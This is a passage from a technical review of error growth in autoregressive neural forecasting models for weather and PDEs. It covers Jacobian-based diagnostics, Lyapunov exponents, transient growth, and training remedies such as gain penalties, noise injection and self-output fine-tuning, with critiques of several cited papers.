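The gain of a step at a given state is the spectral norm of its Jacobian. For the oil reservoir model of Etienam and colleagues, this matrix would have more than 200 billion entries. Fortunately, we can find its norm without ever writing the matrix down. Automatic differentiation, the technique that also computes gradients for training, gives the product $Jv$ for any vector v at about the cost of running the model a few times. A backward pass gives the product $J^\top u$ with the transposed matrix. Power iteration alternates the two:

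1. Pick a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute $u = Jv$. The length of u is the current estimate of the largest stretch.
3. Compute $J^\top u$, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round turns v towards the direction that J stretches most. Take a model whose Jacobian is the same at every state:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

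Starting from v = (1, 0), the first product is (0.9, 0), so the first estimate is 0.9. Multiplying by the transposed matrix gives (0.81, 4.5), which rescales to about (0.18, 0.98). The next estimate is 5.14, which is correct to three digits. Repeated multiplication by A alone would give the largest eigenvalue, 0.9, instead.

If the model's derivatives are unavailable, the difference $[G(x + hv) - G(x)]/h$ with a small h can replace $Jv$. No substitute for the transposed product takes as little computation, but Winkler and Denhard avoid needing it by applying Arnoldi iteration to Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model from Huawei. The method runs the model from a perturbed state and takes the part of the resulting difference that is perpendicular to all earlier perturbations. That part becomes the next perturbation. After m runs, a small m × m matrix approximates the Jacobian on the directions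 explored, and its largest stretches are easy to calculate. The perturbations found grew from the start of the forecast. The method is reliable for the fastest-growing directions, but not for those that shrink.

### Growth over the whole forecast

Multiplying the gains of the single steps gives an upper bound on error growth over many steps, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. For A, six steps with a gain of 5.14 would allow an error to grow more than 18,000-fold. The error can actually grow at most 13.5-fold, because A stretches errors most in one direction but leaves them pointing in another.

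Power iteration on the Jacobian product measures error growth over T steps directly. Each iteration multiplies a vector v by the Jacobians along a held-out trajectory in order, then multiplies the result by their transposes in reverse order.

Over long horizons the numbers can become too large or too small for the computer, and all perturbations turn towards the same direction, so only the fastest growth remains visible. Repeated QR steps solve both problems. Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*, start with several perpendicular perturbations of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix Q. They multiply Q by the Jacobian of each step. Every τ steps they factor the result into a new Q, again with perpendicular columns of length 1, and an upper triangular matrix R. They record the diagonal of R and continue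 with the new Q. After K such factorisations, the estimate of the i-th Lyapunov exponent is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{K\tau\,\Delta t}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln\,(R_j)_{ii}$$

where Δt is the length of a time step.

Williams and colleagues applied this procedure to an echo state network that forecasts the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation from measurements at 25 of 128 grid points, using the closed-loop Jacobian, which includes the feedback of the network's own predictions. Following earlier work, they added one zero exponent to the network's list. The leading exponents then closely matched those of the true equation at two domain sizes. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension, which is calculated from the exponents and roughly counts the system's active degrees of freedom, was 5.25 for the network and 5.24 for the equation on the smaller domain, and 10.25 and 9.92 on the larger one.

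This test is stricter than short-range accuracy because a model can follow one trajectory closely for a while and still behave differently from the real system in the long run. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) scores learned models similarly, by the relative error of the Jacobian at each test state and the average error of the Lyapunov exponents.

### Transient growth

Lyapunov exponents describe only the long run. If we apply the QR procedure to A and start from the two coordinate directions, Q never changes and R equals A at every step. The diagonal entries are 0.9 and 0.8, so both exponents are negative and every error eventually dies out. But the 5 in the corner, which carries errors from the second component into the first, does not enter the exponents at all. An error of (0, 1) develops as follows:

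| Step | Error in first component | Error in second component | Average growth factor per step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.64 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 0.41 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 0.11 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

At each step, the first component loses a tenth of its own error but gains some from the second. At first the gain exceeds the loss, so the error grows, peaking at step 6 at about 13 times its original size. It does not fall below its original size until step 38.

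The model repeats its one-step error at every step, so the effect is permanent. If the model adds 0.01 to the second component each time, the error there settles at 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. That error then adds 0.25 to the first component at every step, while the first component loses a tenth of its accumulated error. The first component's error therefore settles at 2.5, which is 250 times the one-step error.

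Error growth must therefore be measured over the number of steps the forecast will cover. Over six steps, a small error in the starting state can grow by a factor of 13.5. After 100 steps, the same error has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size, and the eigenvalue of 0.9 is a better guide to its behavior. A constant one-step error of 0.01 produces a rollout error of 0.5 after six steps and 1.9 after twenty, which can't be inferred from the eigenvalues alone.

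### How well the largest eigenvalue predicted rollout error

Ainslie and colleagues tested whether they could predict rollout error in advance from the largest eigenvalue of a single Jacobian, taken at the starting state. Their 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation used either a plain fully connected network or a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes a field partly through its wave components. Two models predicted the next state directly, and the other 27 combined a network with one of four numerical integrators. The models also differed in training loss. The state had 1,024 grid values, and the rollouts ran for up to 100,000 steps.

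The eigenvalue separated the two designs. It was 1.049 and 1.062 for the direct models, and at most 1.00034 for the integrator models with the same time step. Comparing models with different time steps requires a growth rate per unit of time, $\ln|\lambda_{\max}|/\Delta t$. This rate was 48 and 60 for the direct models and at most 0.34 for all the others. The leading Lyapunov exponent of the true system is on the order of 0.1. One integrator model took steps 100 times longer than the direct models. Its eigenvalue of 1.019 was close to theirs, but its rate was only 0.19, and its rollout stayed stable.

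The eigenvalue also ranked some closely matched models correctly. Ainslie and colleagues compared implicit and explicit Euler versions of an integrator at three step lengths. The implicit version had a lower growth rate and lower rollout error at every length.

Among the 24 models with explicit integrators, however, the eigenvalue was a poor guide to accuracy in short forecasts. Calculated from the paper's figures, the rank correlation between eigenvalue and error after ten steps is about −0.4, so models with larger eigenvalues tended to have smaller errors. Most of the FNO models were more accurate than the plain networks, and most had larger eigenvalues. Of the two direct models, the FNO also had the larger eigenvalue, but its error was 17 times smaller.

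This is unsurprising for the integrator models, because nearly all of their early error is injected. Over ten steps, an eigenvalue of 1.0002 raises the accumulated error by only about 0.1%. Ainslie and colleagues also tested a formula that multiplies the measured one-step error by the geometric sum, with the eigenvalue as the gain. The formula matched the ten-step error of all 24 models, but the researchers note that this comparison mainly tests the injected error.

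Models with the same eigenvalue can still accumulate different amounts of error. Two FNO models used the same integrator and had an eigenvalue of about 1.0002, but the one trained with an extra penalty on errors in fine detail had an error one-fifth as large after ten steps. Its one-step errors were smaller, and its rollout error had little overlap with the directions of the largest eigenvalues. Over the longest rollouts, several of the plain networks drifted away from the truth despite eigenvalues close to 1, because their one-step errors were too large.

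The method can also miss transient growth, mainly in the direct models, because eigenvalues describe only long-run growth. The integrator models have Jacobians close to the identity, so little transient growth can occur in a single step.

The largest eigenvalue can also be too small. The linear part of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation implies a value of about 1.00025 at the shortest time step, so a model with a much smaller one probably damps disturbances that the real system would amplify.

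### Excess amplification or one-step error?

Errors can grow fast in a model of a chaotic system even when the model is not at fault. Bangera and Gupta's amplification ratio checks whether the model is at fault by comparing the rollout error with the error that the same one-step errors would have produced under the true system's dynamics.

For example, suppose the temperature model with the wrong slope, $G(x) = 0.6x + 9$, starts from 20 °C, where the true temperature stays constant. Its one-step error is 1 degree, and its rollout error approaches 2.5 degrees. With the true slope of 0.5, the same one-step errors would accumulate to 2 degrees, so the ratio of the two rollout errors is 1.25. Correcting the slope without reducing the one-step error would remove a fifth of the rollout error, while halving the one-step error would remove half.

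Bangera and Gupta tested when retraining helps on four chaotic equations in one dimension: the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, a generalised version of it, the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation and the Nikolaevskiy equation. They used five architectures for the small models, which had 8,000–10,000 parameters, and two for the larger models, which had about 33,000. They did 74 training runs across 21 combinations of equation, architecture and size. The comparison left out two combinations in which the models failed from the start.

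The researchers measured every error after one Lyapunov time, the time in which the true system multiplies a small error by about 2.7. One Lyapunov time was between 11 and 123 steps, depending on the equation. They then fine-tuned each model with an added penalty on the difference between its Jacobian and the solver's, in the direction of the model's rollout error. The table shows 12 of the 21 combinations. A run counts as improved if its rollout error fell by more than 10%.

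| Equation and architecture | Parameters | Amplification ratio before | Rollout error after, relative to before | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised KS, FNO | 33,000 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 1 of 5 |
| KS, FNO | 8,000–10,000 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 0 of 3 |
| KS, FNO | 33,000 | 0.96 | 1.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Generalised KS, ResNet | 8,000–10,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 of 3 |
| Ginzburg–Landau, ResNet | 33,000 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
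| Ginzburg–Landau, convolutional | 8,000–10,000 | 2.4 | 0.93 | 1 of 3 |
| Generalised KS, transformer | 8,000–10,000 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 3 of 3 |
| Ginzburg–Landau, transformer | 8,000–10,000 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| KS, ResNet | 33,000 | 6 | 0.043 | 5 of 5 |
| Generalised KS, convolutional | 8,000–10,000 | 7.1 | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| KS, transformer | 8,000–10,000 | 33 | 0.15 | 3 of 3 |
| Nikolaevskiy, ResNet | 33,000 | 40 | 0.012 | 5 of 5 |

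All runs with a ratio of at least 4 improved, with the error falling by an average factor of 8 in the small models and 55 in the larger ones. Almost no run with a ratio of 1.25 or less improved. In the small models, fine-tuning at these ratios raised the rollout error by an average factor of 1.7, because there was no excess amplification to remove and the penalty made the one-step predictions worse. Between these thresholds, 9 of 14 small models and all 6 larger models improved.

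Fine-tuning brought the amplification ratio down to about 1 whatever its initial value, with medians of 0.99 for the small models and 0.93 for the larger ones. The change in rollout error therefore follows a simple rule:

$$\frac{\text{rollout error after}}{\text{rollout error before}} \approx \frac{\text{one-step error after} \,/\, \text{one-step error before}}{\text{amplification ratio before}}$$

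If fine-tuning doubles the one-step error, the rollout error halves when the original ratio was 4 and doubles when it was 1. On a logarithmic scale, the measured changes correlated with this rule's predictions at 0.88 for the small models and 0.99 for the larger ones. Among models with ratios above 1.25, the one-step error changed by a median factor of 2.2 in the small models and 0.68 in the larger ones, which had probably not finished learning the one-step task.

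The rule gives only a rough upper bound on the gain from fine-tuning, because the change in one-step error is unknown beforehand. In a fully trained model the one-step error can only rise, so matching the true Jacobian can reduce the rollout error by at most a factor equal to the amplification ratio.

The result depends little on the exact thresholds. Bangera and Gupta repeated the analysis at 0.5 and 1.5 Lyapunov times and with several nearby thresholds. In the least favorable cases, 2 of 13 low-ratio runs and 14 of 16 high-ratio runs improved.

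For models with a high ratio, adding noise to the training inputs worked about as well as the Jacobian penalty. Among the small models with ratios above 1.25, the penalty gave a lower error than noise in 16 of 25 runs, a difference that could be chance. In the one comparison on a larger model, the best of three noise levels beat the penalty in all five runs. Continuing the one-step training without the penalty or noise improved none of the 42 small runs.

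Computing the amplification ratio requires derivatives of the true map. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes a regional weather model that can supply them, although it uses smooth approximations for some parts, such as its radiation tables. If a simulator doesn't provide derivatives, small differences between two runs can be used instead. The two methods agreed to within one part in a billion on Bangera and Gupta's solvers. Neither method can be used when only a historical record is available.

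### Signs of a misleading measurement

- The growth rate changes when the window gets longer. The window is then too short for a long-run rate, and the result may still include transient growth. For A, a six-step window suggests growth of 54% a step, although every error eventually dies out.
- Halving the perturbation does not halve the distance between the twin rollouts. The perturbation is then too large for the Jacobian approximation. The map $x/\sqrt{x^2+1}$ has a gain of 1 at zero, but a perturbation of 1 shrinks to 0.71, which suggests strong damping. A long window can have the same effect, so Winkler and Denhard recommend cutting it into pieces.
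- The growth depends on the computer's precision. Standard single precision stores a temperature near 20 °C in steps of about 0.000002, so rounding can alter a perturbation of 0.00001 by a tenth. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that rapid early growth in some neural weather models came only from numerical noise. Hassanzadeh and colleagues checked that two runs of Pangu-Weather without any perturbation stayed identical. This check detects random differences between runs, but it can miss rounding errors that depend on the state. They therefore also compared two levels of precision, and found noticeably faster growth at the lower one.
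- The average looks safe but a few states are not. Suppose that a model has a gain of 0.9 at 95 of every 100 steps and a gain of 3 at the other five, which come in a row. On average an error shrinks by about 4% a step, but those five steps multiply it by 243. The largest growth over all starting states and windows belongs in the results, next to the mean.
- All the measurements come from true states. A rollout also passes through predicted states, where the gain may be higher, so it is worth repeating the Jacobian measurements along the model's own rollouts.

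## Training a predictor so that its errors shrink

The error recurrence contains two quantities, the gain and the one-step error. Ordinary training reduces only the one-step error, and the training data may leave the gain almost undetermined. Suppose that two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature, which follows the rule from the first section, half of today's value plus 10. Someone fits a model that predicts both readings, p and q:

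$$p' = 0.5p + 10 + c\,(p-q), \qquad q' = 0.5q + 10 - c\,(p-q)$$

In the records p always equals q, so the model is exactly right for every value of c, and one-step training provides no basis for choosing c. In a rollout, any small error can make p and q differ, and each step then multiplies the difference by 0.5 + 2c. The difference halves at each step when c = 0 but grows by half when c = 0.5, in which case a difference of 0.01 degrees becomes 0.58 after ten steps and 33 after twenty.

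A grid of fluid velocities has far more numbers than a real flow has ways to vary, so a neural network trained on it probably has many undetermined directions of this kind. The builder can supply the missing information either by limiting the model's response to errors directly or by training the model on inputs that already contain errors.

### Penalising the gain

The simplest way to limit the response is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the spectral norm of the Jacobian exceeds a target ρ:

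$$\lVert G(x_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max(0,\ \lVert J_t \rVert - \rho)^2$$

λ is the weight of the penalty, and power iteration computes the norm. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, credit McCabe, Harrington and colleagues (2023) with an early penalty on the Jacobian's norm. With a target of 0.5, such a penalty would keep c between −0.5 and 0 in the thermometer model without losing accuracy.

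The penalty does not guarantee bounded errors, because it lowers the norm only on average over the training states, while the tube theorem requires a limit at every state the rollout might reach. For models that read several past values, the penalty also has to use a weighted norm, because the ordinary norm can't fall below 1.

### Models that contract for any weights

Guaranteeing that errors shrink requires building the limit into the model. For a model with a single slope a, the builder can train another number θ and set $a = \theta/\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, which keeps a between −1 and 1 for any θ. The recurrent equilibrium networks that Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021 extend this idea to large recurrent networks. A formula turns the free parameters into the network's weights and a contraction metric for them, so every choice of parameters gives a contracting network.

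Two copies of the network are guaranteed to converge if they receive the same inputs. This guarantee applies when the network forecasts using only its internal state and outside inputs, such as planned controls. Like the echo state property, it does not apply when the network receives its own predictions as inputs. It also does not make the forecast accurate, because a contracting model cannot follow two true trajectories that stay apart.

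*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) does include the feedback. Its error bound for a recurrent forecaster is finite only under the small-gain condition from the section on bounded errors. The paper proposes capping the spectral norms of the recurrent weight matrices during training to enforce its conditions on the network.

Other models move the dynamics into a *latent state*, an internal list of numbers that an encoder computes from the data and a decoder turns into a forecast. *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) advances the latent state with a single learned matrix, normalised so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The matrix therefore never amplifies a latent error, but it may not shrink one either. The identity matrix, for example, meets the condition, but a constant one-step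 error would accumulate under it in proportion to the number of steps. The measured spectral radius, which must be below 1 for errors to die out, was between 0.59 and 0.96 in all 36 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon.

*Stable by Construction* (Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh, 2026) provides a weaker guarantee than its title suggests. Its model encodes the starting state of a fluid once, advances the latent state with a neural network, and decodes the result. The error bound contains the usual geometric sum, whose ratio is the gain of the latent step, so the bound levels off only if that gain is below 1. The architecture does not enforce this, because each step adds a learned change to the current latent state, and the gain exceeds 1 wherever that change pushes nearby states apart.

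The model is stable because its training adds random noise to the latent states and pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the true next state. Liao and colleagues compared it with a model of closely matched architecture trained without either step. On one set of two-dimensional flows, the relative error over the whole rollout was 0.02 for the model trained with both steps and 22 for the other, whose errors were far larger than the flow itself.

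*Stable Long-Horizon PDE Forecasting via Latent Structured Spectral Propagators* (2026) supports its claim of stability with forecasts for steps 51 to 90, beyond its training horizon. Tests like this are good evidence for the systems tested, but they do not establish a bound on the error at step 1,000.

### Penalties against transient growth

Errors that eventually die out can first grow many times over. Pervez and Locatello used two properties of matrices to design two penalties that limit this transient growth.

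A matrix J is *normal* if $J^\top J = J J^\top$. The spectral norm of a normal matrix equals its spectral radius, so applying it repeatedly cannot make an error grow first and shrink later. The matrix from the earlier sections that turns (a, b) into (2b, a/8) is not normal, because its norm is 2 but its spectral radius is 0.5. The matrix that turns (a, b) into (b/2, a/2) has the same spectral radius, but it is normal and halves every error at every step.

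Two matrices *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. The matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the section on bounded errors do not commute, and alternating them makes errors grow without limit.

The penalties measure how far the model's Jacobians are from having these properties:

$$\lVert J_t^\top J_t v - J_t J_t^\top v \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert J_{t+1} J_t v - J_t J_{t+1} v \rVert^2$$

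Here v is a random vector, and automatic differentiation computes all the products without constructing a Jacobian. Pervez and Locatello add both penalties, with small weights, to the ordinary one-step loss and apply them to the Jacobians of an internal layer. In a U-Net, a convolutional network that coarsens its spatial grid and then refines it, this is the layer with the coarsest grid. The penalties make training take about 20–30% longer but don't slow forecasting.

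The paper's theorem adds little support. It bounds the Jacobian product when the Jacobians are nearly normal and nearly commute, but it also assumes that every Jacobian has a spectral norm of at most some α below 1. That assumption alone limits the norm of a product of T Jacobians to $\alpha^T$, so no error can grow at any step in that norm, which leaves no transient growth to control. The paper's remark that such Jacobians could still amplify errors far beyond $\alpha^T$ contradicts its own earlier inequality. Commutativity is also unnecessary in the theorem's ideal case, where every Jacobian is exactly normal, because each Jacobian's norm then equals its spectral radius and multiplying the norms gives the stated limit.

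The penalties also do not force the gain below 1. The thermometer model's Jacobian is symmetric, and therefore normal, and it is the same at every step, so both penalties are zero for every c, including the value at which differences grow by 50% per step. However, both penalties scale with the fourth power of the Jacobian, so a network can reduce them sixteenfold by halving its Jacobians. Any benefit may therefore come partly from a lower gain rather than from better-aligned Jacobians. The evidence for the method comes from its four experiments.

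### What the penalties achieved

The Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, is not chaotic, so chaos cannot explain a model's errors. Pervez and Locatello trained models on 256 simulations of a single wave, each 200 steps long, and ran them for up to 5,000 steps. The table shows the normalised squared error on a harder test with up to three waves, which can collide. PDE-Refiner, an existing method, cleans up each prediction in several passes and needs five network evaluations per step.

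| Step | Plain U-Net | PDE-Refiner | U-Net with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.061 |

At step 50, the squared error of the model with penalties was 80 times that of the plain model. The two errors were equal at step 200, and by step 5,000 the plain model's error was about 30 times that of the model with penalties. The plain model is therefore the better choice here for a user who needs only 50 steps.

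The clearest reversal came from an FNO. Its one-step squared error was $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ without penalties and $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with them. Yet without penalties, its rollout became unstable around step 100, even on single waves like those in its training data. Its squared error rose from 0.0006 at step 50 to 0.076 at step 100 and 0.31 at step 200, when the error of the model with penalties was still about 0.0015. The unsquared error grew about 5% a step between steps 50 and 100. At that rate, halving the unsquared one-step error would delay the failure by only about 15 steps.

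The barotropic vorticity equation is a simple chaotic model of large-scale atmospheric flow. Errors here are in units of the flow's standard deviation, averaged over three training runs. After one step, the error was 0.0040 for the plain U-Net and 0.0028 for the one with penalties, so in this case the penalties did not reduce one-step accuracy. The ratio of the two errors rose from about 1.4 after one step to 5 after 20 and 20 after 60, so the better first step was not the whole explanation. After 199 steps the errors were 6.0 and 0.67. Two unrelated flows would differ by only about 1.4 standard deviations, so the plain model produced vortices much stronger than any in the real system.

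For sea-surface temperature, models with and without the penalties were trained on 1,200 weeks of observations and compared on only one forecast, which started from a single date and ran for 376 weeks, a little over seven years. The models were equally accurate after one week. After three months the errors were 0.059 without penalties and 0.046 with them, and over the whole forecast the penalties reduced the average error by a factor of three. The predictions of the model without penalties gradually drifted out of phase with the seasons.

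The largest model was FourCastNet, a neural weather model from 2022 that forecasts in six-hour steps. Pervez and Locatello trained the finished model further on three years of its original training data, once with the penalties and once without. The table gives the error in near-ground air temperature for 2018, in degrees, averaged over 41 starting dates.

| Day | Original model | Further training without penalties | Further training with penalties |
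|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.97 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 7.53 | 16.16 | 4.48 |

More one-step training made the day-1 forecast slightly better and the day-10 forecast much worse. The penalties prevented this and reduced day-10 error by 41% relative to the original model, or by 28% in a repeat of the test for 2019. Only one variable benefited, and only in the last few days of the forecast. Day-10 errors for wind, upper-air temperature and pressure patterns stayed within 3% of the original model's.

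In all four experiments, the penalties prevented failures that one-step training had not. The experiments always used both penalties together and did not compare them with a plain norm penalty or with noise in the training inputs. They also compared rollout errors rather than measured Jacobian products, so they do not establish that the penalties worked by reducing transient growth.

### Training on inputs that contain errors

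The other family of remedies changes the training inputs. Data as Demonstrator, a method that Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell published in 2015, works as follows:

1. Train a one-step model on true pairs of states.
2. Roll it out from the start of each training record.
3. Pair each predicted state with the true state that came next in the record, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Train the model again on the enlarged data, and repeat.

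In the first section's example, the model predicts 26 °C for a day whose true temperature is 25. The record shows 22.5 for the following day, so the new training pair is (26, 22.5). The real system would have gone from 26 to 23. Training on this pair teaches the model to predict half a degree too low at 26, which cancels the half degree of error that the true map would have passed on. In the true-gain split, the effective gain was $L_F + s$, where s measured how fast the model's accuracy worsens away from the true trajectory. Training on recorded targets can reduce the effective gain below $L_F$, because the model's errors at predicted states then oppose the errors carried over from earlier steps. A simulator, if available, can supply the correct target, 23, and the model then learns the true gain instead.

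Noise injection skips the rollout and adds random numbers to the training inputs while keeping the targets clean. Researchers adopted it for learned particle simulators in 2020 and later for turbulence simulators. In the thermometer model, noise makes p and q differ in training, so c now matters. The best linear prediction uses only the average of the two readings, which corresponds to a c of about −0.25 and eliminates any difference between them in one step. If the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the noise 0.5, the gain for an error shared by both readings falls only from 0.5 to 0.4975. Training with noise damps errors most in directions where real states hardly vary, which are the directions that one-step training leaves undetermined.

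Noise of the wrong size or shape can increase the error. Liao and colleagues also tested a plain FNO with and without noise in its internal features. The noise cut the relative error from 0.145 to 0.038 on flows with the highest of three viscosities, but raised it from 0.30 to 0.41 on flows with the lowest viscosity and the same type of forcing.

The pushforward trick, from *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, uses the model's real errors instead. The model makes one prediction from a true state, takes that prediction as a fixed input, and learns to predict the true state one step later. Training adjusts the weights only through the last step. Unrolled training, which uses the multi-step loss described earlier, adjusts the weights through every step, so it also accounts for how they affect later inputs. *HERO* (2026) also compares the current rollout with the model's training history to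 measure whether the rollout improves on earlier failures.

### Self-output fine-tuning of weather models

In *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (July 2026), Cai and Lin tested a close relative of the pushforward trick on regional weather forecasts. They started from Aurora, a large weather model from Microsoft, trained it on one-step prediction for each region, and froze a copy. The frozen copy predicts the next state from a true one. The model being trained takes that prediction as input and learns to produce the true state one step later.

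This method was chosen because the distribution shift appears after a single forecast step. The predicted weather maps looked realistic at that point, but a small classifier could tell them from real ones with almost 100% accuracy. This does not by itself show that the difference harms the next forecast.

The table gives the average error, in degrees, in air temperature near the ground after seven days. The methods in the lower rows all started from the same one-step model. The replay buffer stores the model's earlier predictions and uses them as new starting points, so the model also trains on states from later in a rollout.

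| Method | Taiwan and East Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training only | 3.03 | 5.25 | 5.30 |
| Unrolled training, two steps | 2.90 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Random noise | 2.69 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| Replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| Self-output fine-tuning | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.66 |

Self-output fine-tuning reduced the error by 14% around Taiwan, 9% in Europe and 12% in North America. The replay buffer was better in Europe for all four variables in the main comparison. Around Taiwan, random noise achieved four-fifths of the same improvement in temperature. The unrolled training covered only two steps, so longer unrolling might have done better. Each method took another four to six hours on eight processors, after about 24 hours of one-step training.

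Cai and Lin also applied the method to a version of Pangu-Weather that they trained from scratch. It cut the seven-day error in upper-air temperature from 10.7 to 4.5 degrees, but the error near the ground fell only from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees, which is still too large for a useful forecast. Their theorem relates the loss of a long rollout to the fine-tuning loss for a linear model. However, the proof compares rollouts of every length with the true state two steps ahead, so it does not support a seven-day forecast.

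Fine-tuning on a frozen copy's predictions corrects for the copy's errors, which the new model may not share. In the temperature example, the original model, 0.5x + 11, predicts 26 from 30 and 23.5 from 25, each one degree too warm. The true temperatures a day later are 22.5 and 21.25, so fine-tuning fits the line 0.5x + 9.5. This line compensates for inputs that are one degree too warm, but the new model's own predictions no longer have that error, so its rollout ends up 1 degree too cold, where the original's was 2 degrees too warm. If the new model replaces the frozen copy and the process repeats, the constant moves to 10.25, then 9.875, and approaches the correct 10. The gain stays at 0.5 throughout, so a better rollout does not prove that training on predicted states has lowered the gain.

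### A lower gain as an assumption

Several papers attribute the success of rollout training to a smaller gain, but few prove that the gain is smaller. The oil reservoir study by Etienam and colleagues is an example. They trained one model on true states and another on its own rollouts, with an added penalty for violating the simulator's equations. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than predicting the average over all test cases. For gas saturation, R² fell to about 0.38 with the first model and stayed above 0.90 with the second. For pressure, both models ended near 0.80. Because the two models differed in both training inputs and the physics penalty, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

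In its explanation, the paper assumes that rollout training makes the average gain at predicted states smaller than the model's worst-case gain, and concludes that the expected error stays bounded if that average is below 1. The conclusion may not hold even if the assumption is true. Suppose a model has a gain of 0 in half of all reservoirs and 1.8 in the other half. The average gain is 0.9 at every step, but after ten steps an early error is 357 times as large in the second half, and about 180 times as large on average across all reservoirs.

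According to another theorem in the paper, a strong enough physics penalty makes the model contract. The proof assumes that the true system brings distant states closer together, but uses this to bound the Jacobian, which describes states that are very close. The map $F(x) = 2\sin x$ shows why this fails. Its outputs are never more than 4 apart, so any two states more than 5 apart move closer together, but near zero it roughly doubles small errors. The paper also argues that the true gain for gas saturation can exceed 1 near a moving gas front. If so, a model that matched the simulator's equations perfectly would have that gain too.

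The gain of 1.15 for the model trained on true states was not measured directly either. Etienam and colleagues estimated it from the decline in R², then used it to explain that same decline. This doesn't undermine the improvement in gas saturation, but a builder who wants to rely on a lower gain needs to measure it after training.

*IADR* presents its rollout bound as conditional on an assumed gain. *U-HNO* (2026) lists the three conditions its stability argument needs, states that it has not verified all of them, and does not claim a theorem.

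### What the remedies cost

The most common drawback is lower one-step accuracy, as the wave experiments showed. The choice of architecture can involve the same trade-off. In *Cellular Sheaf Neural Operators for Structure-Preserving Surrogate Modeling of Constrained PDEs* (2026), a U-Net had the lowest one-step error on a magnetised fluid but the highest error at the end of the rollout, 0.90 compared with 0.59 for the paper's own model.

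Too much damping ruins a forecast by shrinking the signal along with the errors. Suppose a system keeps every temperature anomaly at its full size, and the training noise has a tenth of the anomalies' standard deviation. The best coefficient on the noisy inputs is then 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Errors now fade, but only 37% of the anomaly is left after 100 steps. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* describes the end of this process as a prediction that settles at a fixed point while the real system keeps moving.

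Unrolled training can also blur the output. If a vortex is equally likely to be in either of two places ten steps from now, the forecast with the lowest squared error shows a half-strength vortex in both. Training on the ten-step error therefore favors a model that weakens the vortex along the way. Blur has other causes too. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) found that standard neural operators quickly lost fine detail in rollouts, while its model, which generates samples instead of averages, kept the level of detail stable.

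Memory use grows with the number of unrolled steps because the computer has to store every step's intermediate results until it adjusts the weights. Even with two steps, Cai and Lin had to halve the number of examples they processed at a time.

Gradients, the derivatives used to update each weight, become unreliable over long rollouts. *Large Distant Gradients Need Not Be Reliable* (2026) shows that a weight's effect on the prediction follows the same kind of recurrence as the rollout error. Each step multiplies the accumulated effect by the Jacobian and adds a new effect. If every step adds the same amount, a gain of 0.9 makes the total level off at ten times that amount. With a gain of 1.1, the total exceeds 1,100 times that amount after 50 steps, so a few long rollouts can dominate training.

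A common remedy is to cut the rollout into windows of K steps and ignore effects that cross from one window to the next. Etienam and colleagues show that the ignored part shrinks in proportion to $\rho^K$. With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 0.35 for ten steps and 0.015 for forty. But the result assumes the model already contracts on average, so it doesn't cover models whose errors still grow, which need the training most.

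### Choosing a remedy

Every remedy has drawbacks, so the measurements in the previous section should be made before applying one. Where a simulator is available, Bangera and Gupta's amplification ratio is the most useful measurement because it shows whether a lower gain is worth the drawbacks.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One-step errors are large, but the model does not amplify them more than the true system does | More data, a larger model or longer one-step training | Rollout error, which can rise while the one-step error falls |
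| The model repeats the same small bias at every step | Training on its own predictions, refreshed as the model changes | Overcorrection if the predictions come from a frozen copy |
| Errors grow in directions in which real states hardly vary | Noise in the inputs, or training on its own predictions | Fading signals and lost detail |
| The true system damps errors but the model does not | A penalty on the gain, or a contracting architecture that covers the feedback | A norm that is too strict for the system |
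| Errors die out eventually but grow a great deal first | Pervez and Locatello's two penalties | Accuracy in short forecasts |
| The true system amplifies errors itself | Matching the true system's Jacobian, without forcing the model to contract | The need for a simulator or its derivatives |
| The forecast becomes too smooth or stops changing | Less noise, a weaker penalty or shorter unrolling | The return of fast error growth |

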